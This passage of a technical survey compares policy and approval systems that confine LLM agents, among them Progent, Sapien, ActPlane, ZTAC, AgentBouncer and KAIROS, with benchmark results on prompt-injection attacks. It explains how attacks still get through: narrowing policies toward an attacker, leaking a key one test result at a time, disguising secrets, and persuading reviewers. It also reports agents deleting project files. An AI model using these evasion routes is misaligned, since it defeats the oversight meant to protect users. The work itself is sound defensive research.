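*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Ordinary code checks each tool call and refuses any that no rule allows. After a call, the model decides, without seeing the result, whether the policy might need to change. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

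The result may contain an attacker's text, so Progent doesn't simply accept the proposal. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and otherwise it is an expansion. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true, to look for a call that P′ allows and P does not. It applies narrowings automatically, but an expansion needs approval from the user or from a rule the user has set.

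In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails in a Slack message, and one of those emails contains a prompt injection.

| What has just happened | Change that the model proposes | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has read the to-do list | Allow reading emails, looking up the user's Slack account and sending Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
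| The agent has found the user's account | Allow Slack messages only to that account | Narrowing, applies at once |
| The agent has read the recent emails | Allow sending the inbox to a stranger, if the injection fools the model | Expansion, and the approver can refuse |

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement: between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink.

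On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy, never changed | 2.5% |
| Every proposed change approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On Agent Security Bench, a second set of injection tests, automatic approval reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before on both benchmarks. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user would have had few to review.

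The headline figures of 1.0% and 3.9% come from runs in which every expansion was approved to imitate a careless user, so the solver prevented nothing. The results mostly reflect how well GPT-4o writes policies. Most of the benefit on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it saw any outside text.

### When the model writes a wrong policy

Monotonic confinement limits later policies relative to an earlier one, so it can't correct a first policy that allows too much. On Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining attacks succeeded because the name and description of the attacker's tool resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed to fit the task. The model's policy therefore allowed the tool, and the enforcement code applied that policy correctly. Handwritten rules reduced successful attacks to zero, but the people who wrote them knew which tools to trust.

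An update that narrows the policy can be wrong too. After the first approval in the to-do example, the agent may send Slack messages to anyone. If an attacker's text then persuaded the model to limit messages to the attacker's account, the solver would accept the change because the policy already allowed that recipient. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires, such as one that steers the agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

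An agent may also have aims of its own. If the same model writes the policy, as GPT-4o did in these tests, the policy writer may share those aims. Keeping outside text away from the policy writer protects it from injection but does not prevent this.

Zheng and colleagues tested model-written policies on 361 safety tasks, which asked an agent to do ordinary office or personal work that involved an unsafe step, such as sending out credentials. For each task, a GPT-5.5 agent read only the description and wrote bans on dangerous operations, which ActPlane loaded before the agent started. Each policy was written for one task, but the agent couldn't change the policy while it worked.

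Without protection, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane prevented the unsafe behavior in 78 of them (74%). The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful text in files, or changes inside a separate service such as a database. In the cases involving a separate service, the policy covered the right danger, but the agent acted through a route that ActPlane did not observe. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the unprotected agent had behaved safely, which suggests that many of the bans were too broad.

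### Policies that remember earlier calls

Some permissions depend on facts that the agent can only discover while it works. If the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week, nobody knows the right recipient or amount until the agent has read the list of transactions. Progent would ask a model to rewrite the policy at that point. Sapien, by Tiffany and colleagues, instead writes the dependence into the policy from the beginning. In simplified form, the policy is:

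```
list_transactions@past .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender_in_past),
           amount=PREDICATE(is_amount_in_past))
```

The first line requires the agent to read the transactions and stores the result under the name `past`. The full stop means "followed by". The agent may then send money, but only to a sender in last week's transactions and only in an amount that appears there. The policy language can also express choices, repetition, and separate jobs whose steps the agent may mix in any order. Sapien tracks every position in the policy that the agent's calls so far could have reached, and refuses a call that fits none of them.

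An attacker may be able to change the data that these conditions use, but not the conditions themselves. But the policy above checks the recipient and the amount separately, so a compromised agent could still send the largest sum in the list to someone who had paid one dollar. A tighter policy would require both to come from the same transaction.

When the user refers to another source, such as a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it only after the agent has fetched that source. Anyone who can edit the list may influence that part of the policy. For conditions that ordinary code can't check, such as whether an email summarises a document faithfully, a policy can rely on a language model's yes-or-no answer, which is less certain than a check in code.

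Tiffany and colleagues measured security by whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would carry out an attack, rather than by how often a particular agent gave in to one. This measure resembles the damage bound. Sapien ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. On Toolathlon, it ruled out about twice as many attacks as a simple list of allowed tools did. Under Sapien, agents completed almost as many tasks as they did without restrictions.

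These figures are for a harder case than Progent's, in which the agent does whatever the attacker wants. However, Sapien assumes that the model writing the policy is properly trained and uncompromised. A vague request will also lead to a loose policy.

### Policies prepared for each purpose

A policy can fit the task without being new each time. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, present CSAgent, which controls agents that operate a computer through tools, shell commands or clicks. Developers write its policies in advance, usually with a language model's help, and supply them with each application. For every function, they list the purposes a user might have and the conditions for each:

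| Purpose of deleting a file | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | The file is in a temporary directory and is old enough |
| Remove a particular file | The user named the file, and the system does not depend on it |
| Remove duplicates | The file is a confirmed duplicate or outdated, and a recent backup exists |

When a request arrives, a language model chooses the matching purpose from the list. A separate service then checks the conditions before each action. For agents that click buttons, CSAgent first uses an earlier analysis of the application's source code to identify which function a button triggers.

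One reason to prepare policies early is consistency. Gong and colleagues asked a model to write policies for the same functions several times, with its randomness setting at zero. On a scale where 1 means identical, the policies' average similarity was about 0.76, with 0.91 for structure and 0.60 for meaning. Two users with the same request could therefore get different protection from a system like Conseca. CSAgent gives all users of an application the same policies, so a correction reaches everyone.

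Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks in tests on three benchmarks, added 6.83% to the running time and reduced useful work by 9.33%. The conditions are fixed, but a model still chooses which ones apply. If the model mistakes a request to remove one file for a general clean-up, the service will check the wrong conditions. Developers also have to predict what users will want, although there is a fallback for requests that match no listed purpose.

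### Narrowing a policy without widening it

A company can combine both approaches by fixing its most important limits permanently and letting each task add more. The rule for combining them is that a task policy may narrow the global policy but never widen it:

A(combined) = A(global) ∩ A(task)

The global policy then allows every sequence of requests that the combined policy allows. A wrong task policy can stop useful work or fail to add protection, but it can't raise the bound on damage above the global policy's.

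ActPlane applies this rule through policy domains. A domain is a set of rules for one process and everything it starts. Each new domain inherits all the rules of its parent and may add its own:

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

Suppose the company bans network connections for any process that has read the secrets file. The developer's project adds a rule that the tests must pass before a commit. The coding agent then starts a sub-agent to update the documentation and lets it write only in the `docs` directory.

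| What the sub-agent tries | Company's domain | Project's domain | Sub-agent's domain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a page in `docs` | No objection | No objection | No objection | Allowed |
| Edit the source code | No objection | No objection | Forbidden | Refused |
| Commit before the tests pass | No objection | Forbidden | No objection | Stopped |
| Send data after reading the secrets file | Forbidden | No objection | No objection | Refused |

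If the sub-agent asks to remove the company's ban, a checker in the kernel rejects the request because it would change an inherited rule. The checker also rejects less direct attempts, such as creating a label that would trigger the project rule's exception for commits after successful tests. Only a rule's author can switch it off, and only within the domain where the author wrote it and the domains below.

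Agents appear to use this freedom to add rules. In a test on 21 coding tasks, a policy-writing agent made 110 changes to refine the rules for the sub-agent that did the work. ActPlane can't yet add every type of rule while an agent runs. Rules about the order of events are among those that need further development.

Progent also places permanent rules above its task policies but combines them differently. It checks the permanent policy first and uses the task policy only for calls that the permanent one neither allows nor forbids. A permanent ban therefore holds whatever task policy the model writes. But the task policy can't restrict a call that the permanent policy allows, and it can allow one that the permanent policy doesn't cover. Shi and colleagues state the guarantee as A(global, task) ⊆ A(global). By their definition, A(global) contains only calls that the permanent policy allows,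 so the formula is false whenever the task policy allows a call that the permanent policy doesn't cover. An organisation that uses Progent should therefore write its essential limits as explicit bans.

In ActPlane, the sub-agent's own limits apply only to the processes it starts. If the developer later runs a script that the sub-agent left in `docs`, the company's ban covers the script only when the company has also loaded the ban for that session.

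## Human approval as the exception to a policy

Even if a company combines permanent rules with rules for each task, an agent may make requests that neither set covers. If the coding agent unexpectedly needs the database password to run the tests, allowing the request exposes the password and refusing it stops the work. Most policies can therefore also hold a request until a person approves or refuses it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined ask for approval while the agent works.

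### How an approval enlarges the damage bound

Suppose a policy P allows some requests, refuses others and holds the rest for a reviewer. Let P_strict be the version that refuses every held request, and P_open the version that allows every held request. Whatever the reviewer decides,

D(P_strict) ⊆ D(P with the reviewer) ⊆ D(P_open).

A reviewer who approves everything gives the agent the largest of these sets. Effects that nobody should ever approve therefore belong under deny rules, so that a reviewer can't allow them by mistake.

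How far one approval enlarges the bound depends on how long it lasts. In this example, the developer lets the test command read the secrets file:

| Approval | What the agent may do | What it adds to the damage bound |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Run the tests with the file this time | Anything the agent can do with the password, such as posting it in a comment |
| For the session | Run them again, including after it has edited them | The same for any secret added to the file before the session ends |
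| Standing rule | Run them in every later session | The same in tasks that don't need the database, after the agent has read text that nobody has written yet |

Even the single approval can have permanent effects, because the agent can't unread a password.

A saved rule can also cover much more than the request that prompted it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) shows a session in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex presented a long shell script for approval and offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting would permit any edit the command can make. A rule for the exact script would be safer but almost useless, because Codex is unlikely to write the same script twice.

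Wang and colleagues found that "always allow" choices and session-wide approvals keep widening an agent's permissions, and that no production system has a principled way to narrow them again.

### The study of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing harm. Most reports involve more than one cause. The runtime's safeguards were a factor in 218, the model's mistakes in 168, and the user's review of requests in 105.

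In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often by switching to a mode that skips all prompts. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in the script. Reading the prompt more carefully would not help, because it shows the command but not its effects.

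Some users turned to automatic approval because the rules were strict. One user of the coding program Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The collection can't show how often approvals fail, because nobody counted the approvals that caused no harm in the same period. People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a bad request they refused, and a secret that leaks unnoticed may never be reported. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but these numbers also depend on how many people use each product and where they complain. Some of the 105 cases describe only weaknesses, so that total is not a count of disasters a better reviewer would have stopped.

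### An experiment on rules that users write

If people approve too much when prompted, they might do better by setting rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional background in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

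One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a language model passed on. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
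| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote rules blocked the least. Its adjusted rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap to automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the necessary actions in every group, with 94.1% under approval of each action, 96.9% under automated review, and a similarly high share under user-written rules. The rules cut the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

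Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so 199 of the group's 245 overreach attempts came back to them as prompts. They approved 133 of these (67%), compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action and 46% under automated review. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompted actions that they themselves had marked "never" in a questionnaire beforehand.

The automated reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to participants, so participants had approved every one that went ahead in that group. Even when a reviewing model escalates the right requests, the user can still approve them by mistake.

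The study can't explain why people who wrote rules approved more. They were prompted only about actions that their own "ask" rules covered, so the groups did not face quite the same choices. The four categories were also broad, and three of them contained both necessary actions and overreach, so "never" would have blocked necessary actions. That does not explain the choices about private information, the fourth category, where every action was overreach. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" there, though they could not have known when they wrote the rule that it would block nothing necessary.

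The experiment put no real money or data at stake, and an agent can overreach without causing harm. For example, in the group that approved each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. The experiment also had no attacker, so it is evidence about a misbehaving agent that offers plausible extra actions. A compromised agent could make its requests look more necessary.

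### How developers answer prompts

One might expect professional developers to review requests more carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Some of the answers below overlap.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
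| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges | 76.6% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant administrator rights | 56.1% |

Participants described their own behaviour, and the researchers recruited them through contacts and social media, so the true level of care may be lower. The growing carelessness is a sign of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with answering many similar prompts. One developer said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

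Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most requests are legitimate, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a reviewer who almost never needs to refuse gets little practice at spotting a request that should be refused. The sandbox that cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% helps by removing many routine ones. A compromised agent can make bad requests harder to spot, since it chooses when to ask, how often, and what reason to give.

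The risk developers see in a permission also differs from the maximum damage it allows. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, although an agent has to read a secret before it can leak it.

Yan suggests that a system could learn from repeated decisions. After a user approves several messages to the same person, it could propose a rule for that person and leave messages to anyone else under "ask". Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Asking the user to confirm the proposed rule doesn't resolve this, since a tired user may approve it too.

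### What an approval should be bound to

Even a careful decision protects nothing if the agent can spend it on something else. ZTAC, whose broker holds sensitive requests for a reviewer, ties each approval to the details that the reviewer saw. An approval a covers a request x only if

object(x) = object(a), content(x) = content(a), agent(x) = agent(a), time(x) < expiry(a), and a is unused.

Each condition rules out a different misuse:

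| The approval is bound to | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The resolved object | The agent makes the approved name lead to another file |
| The exact request | The agent keeps the approved command but changes its arguments |
| The requesting agent | Another agent uses the approval |
| An expiry time | The agent saves the approval until circumstances have changed |
| A single use | The agent repeats an action that the reviewer meant to allow once |

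Commey also binds the approval of a commit to the state of the repository, so the agent can't add other changes after the review.

In tests of ZTAC, the broker held 14 of 74 attacks for review, so their outcome depended on the reviewer. Ordinary work needed eight approvals across 46 operations. The binding ensures that the agent can do only what the reviewer approved, but Commey explicitly excludes cases where a misleading description persuades the reviewer to approve something harmful.

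A tightly bound approval is the safest form, but it also causes the most fatigue because it works only once and so doesn't prevent the next prompt. A compromise is to keep the rule but bind it to an object. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, prompts the user about the path that a program tries to open and can save the answer for that path. The rule then applies whichever command the agent uses and, unlike the `sed -i` rule, doesn't extend to other files.

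### A model that judges each access

Another response to fatigue is to replace the human reviewer with a model that doesn't get tired. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, apply this to system calls, where a check can catch a malicious program inside a command that looked harmless. The kernel pauses each file, program or process request and passes it to a supervisor outside the agent's container. The supervisor then goes through these steps:

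1. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the same run.
2. It checks a prepared list of 60 permissions for things that most tasks need, such as system programs and shared libraries.
3. It checks whether the model has extended an earlier approval to a directory that contains the requested file.
4. If none of these applies, it asks the model.

The model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's explanation for that call and the access request. It judges whether the task needs the access and whether the access is safe. It refuses unsafe access even when the task needs it. The less clear the need is, the more certain the model must be that the access is safe. A proxy handles web requests the same way and sends the model their address and content.

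Joos and Pradel created 340 attacks by combining 85 harmful goals with four delivery methods: text planted in the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and a poisoned repository. The agent faced these attacks while working on programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports.

| | No protection | Prepared list only | List and model |
|---|---|---|---|
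| Successful attacks | 99.41% | 0% | 10.59% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 71.47% | 8.24% | 72.94% |

The middle column corresponds to P_strict, because the system refused everything it would otherwise have sent to the model. This stopped every attack but also prevented the agent from writing its changes to files. Using the model restored nearly all the work but let 36 attacks through.

It was also practical to run. In an average task, only about 8 of 28,167 decisions reached the model. A task took 108 seconds instead of 60, and the model calls cost about a third of a US cent.

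The remembered decisions carry the same risk as a human's standing rule, though they last only one run. In one case, the model let a harmless command read a file about the computer's processors and extended that approval to all of `/sys`, a directory of system settings. A malicious tool later read a different setting there without another check. Such reuse accounted for two of the 36 successful attacks. If the model approves a script and the agent then changes it, the new version may also start without review, although any new file or network access it attempts still needs a decision.

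Most of the other successful attacks consisted of steps that look harmless on their own, such as reading a configuration file. The model's input also omits what a program writes to a file, so the model let through 5 of 20 attempts to put malicious code in the shell's start-up file, which some legitimate tasks also change.

An attacker can also try to influence the model. Joos and Pradel withhold tool outputs from it, but the task and the agent's explanation may contain an attacker's words. Attacks that planted text in the task succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the rest. The tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the model's decisions, and the design assumes that the agent can be manipulated but is not malicious. An agent with aims of its own would write its explanations to persuade the reviewer.

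### Transactions that hold effects back

A reviewer, human or not, usually has to approve a command before seeing what it does. A transaction allows the review to happen after the command has run. The agent works on a private copy, and its changes reach the real files only after somebody has checked them. YoloFS does this by keeping every file change separate until the user accepts or discards the agent's work. It also shows the agent what each command changed and lets the agent return to an earlier state.

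Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent accepted the changes as normal, so the user would have had to catch them in the final review. In a separate set of 112 simple file tasks, users of YoloFS would have answered 0.4 prompts per task instead of 0.9, with about the same success rate. But a compromised agent would not reverse its own damage, and the final review still requires the user to approve changes, in a larger batch. YoloFS also has to ask before a sensitive read, because discarding changes can't undo a read.

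Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, extend the idea to network requests and postpone only the doubtful effects. Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine and gives its policy three outcomes:

- **Refuse**, if an explicit rule forbids the effect.
- **Release**, if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source and its data may go to that destination.
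- **Defer**, in every other case.

The agent continues working while Kairos holds a deferred effect. File changes go to a copy. A request that would change something on a server waits at a proxy, and the agent receives a placeholder reply. Before anything becomes irreversible, a separate model or a person reads the record of events and releases or refuses the held effects. Neither can override an explicit ban.

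In one example, an online guide tells the agent to install a script that runs before every commit. Many projects have such scripts, so it would not be sensible to allow them all or refuse them all. Kairos holds the script for a later decision while the agent continues. When the agent makes a commit, the script runs and tries to send the developer's private key to a stranger. The policy refuses the request, and the decision-maker has a good reason to discard the script. This works only if the harm appears before the decision is made. A script that does nothing until the following week would give no such evidence.

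Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo and two benchmarks that extend it. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers the next step as it works, and AutoDojo has an attacker that rewrites its text after each failure. The results for unprotected agents on these two benchmarks come from the benchmarks' own publications.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, Kairos | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, Kairos |
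|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The last two columns are for runs without an attack. When Kairos refused every effect that it would have deferred, the attack rate on AgentDojo hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks. Deferring those effects therefore restored the lost work without a measurable loss of security. This is a better trade-off than AgentBouncer's, though the two systems were tested on different attacks. The policy released 83% of effects in ordinary runs without calling the model, and the model calls added 17.7% to the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

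The benchmarks simulate their tools in software, so the attack tests went through an adapter instead of the virtual machine. Each configuration ran only once. The tests measure the decisions well but provide little evidence about the virtual machine's isolation.

Some effects also can't be held for later approval. When the agent fetches a web page, it needs the real reply before it can continue, so the decision-maker must judge the request at once, as AgentBouncer's model does. Holding other effects disrupts later steps that depend on them. On AgentDyn under attack, tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

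The decision-maker has to read untrusted text to judge an effect, so that text can persuade it. The adaptive attacks that still succeeded exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the decision-maker treated the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's own.

Kairos recognises trusted values and secrets by comparing text. An agent that deliberately disguises a secret can therefore send it to an approved destination under the policy, and the decision-maker never sees the effect.

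## The models compared on the same attacks and the same work

The systems described so far faced different attacks, so their success rates can't show which kind of policy protects best. Running one agent on the same job under each kind of policy gives a rough comparison. The coding agent again has to fix the bug in the newest issue, run the tests and post a comment when they pass. This time the stranger who wrote the issue chooses every tool call the agent makes.

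### One agent under four policies

The comparison assumes that the attacker controls the model's output but not the runtime's code. It also assumes that the tests read the database password from the secrets file and reach the database through a local socket on the laptop, and that the model runs on its provider's servers, so the runtime needs a connection to them.

The four policies are:

- Tool rules: the file reader and the search tool may not open the secrets file, and the editor may write only in the project. The shell may run the project's tests.
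- Sandbox: the whole agent may write only in the project and connect only to the package registry, the issue tracker and the model's provider. The secrets file is either readable or hidden.
- Labels: ContractWarden gives the secrets file the setting `no_egress` and restricts nothing else.
- Global policy narrowed for the task: permanent rules set the same limits as the sandbox with the secrets file hidden. Only a trusted launcher may give the tests that file. It runs them on a throwaway copy of the project with no outside connections, and returns only "passed" or "failed". For this task, a proxy that holds the tracker's credentials accepts comments only on the newest issue.

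The fourth policy combines mechanisms from earlier sections, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Policy | Agent can still read | Agent can still change | Agent can still send | Legitimate step lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool rules | Everything the developer's account can read | Everything the account can write, and the company's servers through the cloud keys | Anything, to anyone | None |
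| Sandbox, secrets readable | Everything the account can read | The project, and anything the developer may edit on the tracker | Anything it can read, through the three approved sites | None |
| Sandbox, secrets hidden | The project and system files | The project, and anything the developer may edit on the tracker | The project's contents, through the three approved sites | Running the tests |
| Labels | Everything the account can read | Everything the account can write on the laptop | Any undeclared file, until the agent reads the secrets file | Posting the comment |
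| Global and task policy | The project, system files and the result of each test run | The project, and comments on the newest issue | The project's contents, through the three approved sites | Reading the tests' error messages |

The sandbox in the second row is less safe than it looks in the table. It keeps the agent away from the company's servers, but the agent can put the cloud keys in a comment, and the attacker can then use them from another computer. The protection from limiting what an agent can change therefore depends on which credentials it can send out.

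Labels alone protect only the declared secrets file. A compromised agent could publish the developer's other documents before reading it. Labels also block legitimate work, because the first test run cuts the runtime off from the network.

Under the fourth policy, the agent can edit the tests so that their result depends on the password. Each run then reveals at most one bit, apart from what its timing reveals, so leaking a random 128-bit key would take at least 128 runs. A limit of ten runs per task would cap the leak at ten bits, but an honest agent might need more runs to fix a difficult bug. The policy also doesn't protect the source code, which the agent may read and post in a public comment.

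The sandbox rows apply only if the sandbox surrounds the whole agent. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code covers only shell commands, so an attacker who took over the agent's own process would have everything in the first row.

### The test with 74 attacks

Commey ran a similar comparison with working software. The test project was a small Python program that contained a password file. A private key, a shell start-up file and a second agent's workspace were outside the project. Local servers stood in for approved and forbidden websites.

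Five configurations faced the same 74 attacks:

- No defence ran every request as given.
- The allowlist checked the text of paths, the names of version-control commands and the names of websites.
- The third configuration added a sandbox around started programs. They could read anything, but could write only in the project and a temporary directory, and had no network.
- The fourth was ZTAC's broker without the cell that confines the agent's own process.
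- The last was the full system.

Scripts carried out the attacks, so the results don't depend on whether an AI model follows injected instructions. Every secret was a unique string, and a separate check looked for actual effects, such as whether the string had reached a server or a file had changed. Eight attacks planted a file for another tool. For three of them, the check then ran that tool, as the developer would. The other five needed an interactive editor, so the check only confirmed that the harmful file was in place.

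With no defence, all 74 attacks succeeded. The table shows how many succeeded against each of the other four configurations and, in brackets, how many were held for a reviewer.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Allowlist | Allowlist and sandbox | Broker without cell | Full ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Started programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
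| Files that another tool runs later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Network requests | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's process acting directly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1) |
| All types | 74 | 66 | 56 | 12 (13) | 2 (14) |

The sandbox stopped ten attacks that the allowlist had let through, all of which involved files or launching programs. It did not stop attacks through files that another tool runs later, because the developer opens those files outside the sandbox.

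Ten of the 74 attacks copy the mechanism of flaws that security researchers disclosed in commercial agents in 2025 and 2026. All ten succeeded against the allowlist alone, and six succeeded against the allowlist combined with the sandbox. ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review.

### Work and time lost under ZTAC

Commey also tried 46 ordinary operations, such as editing a file or running the tests, with a simulated reviewer who approved every request. All 46 were completed under both the allowlist and the sandbox. Under ZTAC, 43 were completed, with eight approval prompts.

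Multi-step workflows were affected more, because one refusal can stop every later step. The two simpler configurations completed all seven, and ZTAC completed four. One of the workflows that failed needed a virtual environment, which is a separate set of Python libraries for one project. Another was a build that starts other programs. The third used a shortcut that commits every changed file at once, which ZTAC refuses because those files could change after the review. An agent could avoid the third failure by selecting the files first, but many real projects need builds that start other programs.

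The delays were small. These are median times:

| Operation | Without ZTAC | With ZTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Small file read | Under 0.1 ms | 4.0 ms |
| Small file write | 4.0 ms | 7.1 ms |
| Web request to a local server | Under 0.1 ms | 4.0 ms |
| Starting Python | 8.0 ms | 26.4 ms |
| Starting the agent's process, once per session | 6.1 ms | 11.0 ms |

Authentication takes about 3.6 of the 4.0 milliseconds, mostly to save each request to disk so that nobody can replay it after a restart. The broker handles one request at a time, and at most about 300 small reads a second. Agents that share a broker may therefore have to wait for each other, especially when one runs a long program.

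### Which conclusions survive

Commey built the defence, the attacks and the weaker configurations. Some of the 74 attacks are in the set because an earlier version of ZTAC failed to stop them, and Commey then fixed it. Nobody improved the allowlist or the sandbox in the same way, so the comparison favours ZTAC, and its score of 2 is probably better than it would be on new attacks.

The allowlist also had no rules for sensitive files and no way to ask a person for approval, so a plain request for the password file succeeded. One deny rule would have stopped it. Real products do more than this. For example, Claude Code by default asks before it writes to some protected paths, including its own settings folder, though Anthropic warns that the mode without prompts skips this check too. Commey's sandbox was stricter than Anthropic's on network access. It blocked launched programs from the network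 completely, whereas Anthropic's lets them reach approved sites through a proxy. Commey did not test running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine.

Eleven attacks forged requests or misused approvals, but the simpler configurations have no signatures or approvals. Without those eleven, 55 of the remaining 63 attacks succeeded against the allowlist, 45 against the sandbox and 2 against ZTAC. Also excluding the ten direct attacks, which succeed whenever nothing confines the agent's process, gives 45, 35 and 2 out of 53. The ranking stays the same, but none of these fractions estimates how often a real attack would succeed, because the totals depend on how many variants of each attack Commey wrote.

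A fairer test of ZTAC's design comes from removing one part at a time, because the rules and the attacks then stay the same:

| Part removed from ZTAC | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Approval step, so that sensitive requests run at once | 18 |
| Cell around the agent's process | 10 |
| Path rules in the sandbox for started programs | 7 |
| Finding the object behind a name | 5 |
| Tying approvals to that object and the project's state | 2 |

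The last two rows test the central idea of *Names Are Not Objects*. They share one attack, so checking names instead of objects accounts for six attacks in total. Having rules for sensitive files at all, and a person to enforce them, matters more in this set of attacks. Defences overlap, so the rows don't add up to the full difference between 56 and 2.

The first row also shows the effect of a careless reviewer. When the approval step was removed, 13 of the 14 attacks that ZTAC had held for review succeeded. With a reviewer who approves everything, about 15 attacks would therefore succeed instead of 2.

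Some findings don't depend on the totals. One successful attack is enough to show that a boundary has a gap, and the gaps in the allowlist and the command sandbox follow from their design. All ten direct attacks succeeded against the broker without the cell, and none succeeded with it. This is strong evidence that whatever a checkpoint checks must also be confined. Some workflows were also lost, but seven jobs on one small project are too few to give a general rate.

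### ActPlane's benchmark of project rules

ActPlane's main benchmark instead measures whether an agent ends up following a project's rules. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules, such as running the tests before a commit, from their collection of instruction files. For each rule, an agent wrote five sequences of actions. Two obeyed the rule and three broke it, one with a plain tool call, one inside a script and one inside a file that looked harmless. That made 76 compliant sequences and 114 violations.

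The researchers replayed each sequence under five systems and let an agent continue for up to five more steps:

- a language model that judges each tool call from a prompt
- text patterns that match tool calls
- FIDES, with its labels on messages and tool results
- ActPlane's kernel labels, with only a generic error when they block something
- the full ActPlane, which tells the agent which rule it broke and how to comply

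| System | Violations resolved, of 114 | Obedient sequences left alone, of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the others. Its lead came from violations involving scripts and disguised files, which the first three systems rarely caught because they inspect only the tool call. On plain tool calls, all the systems performed about equally well.

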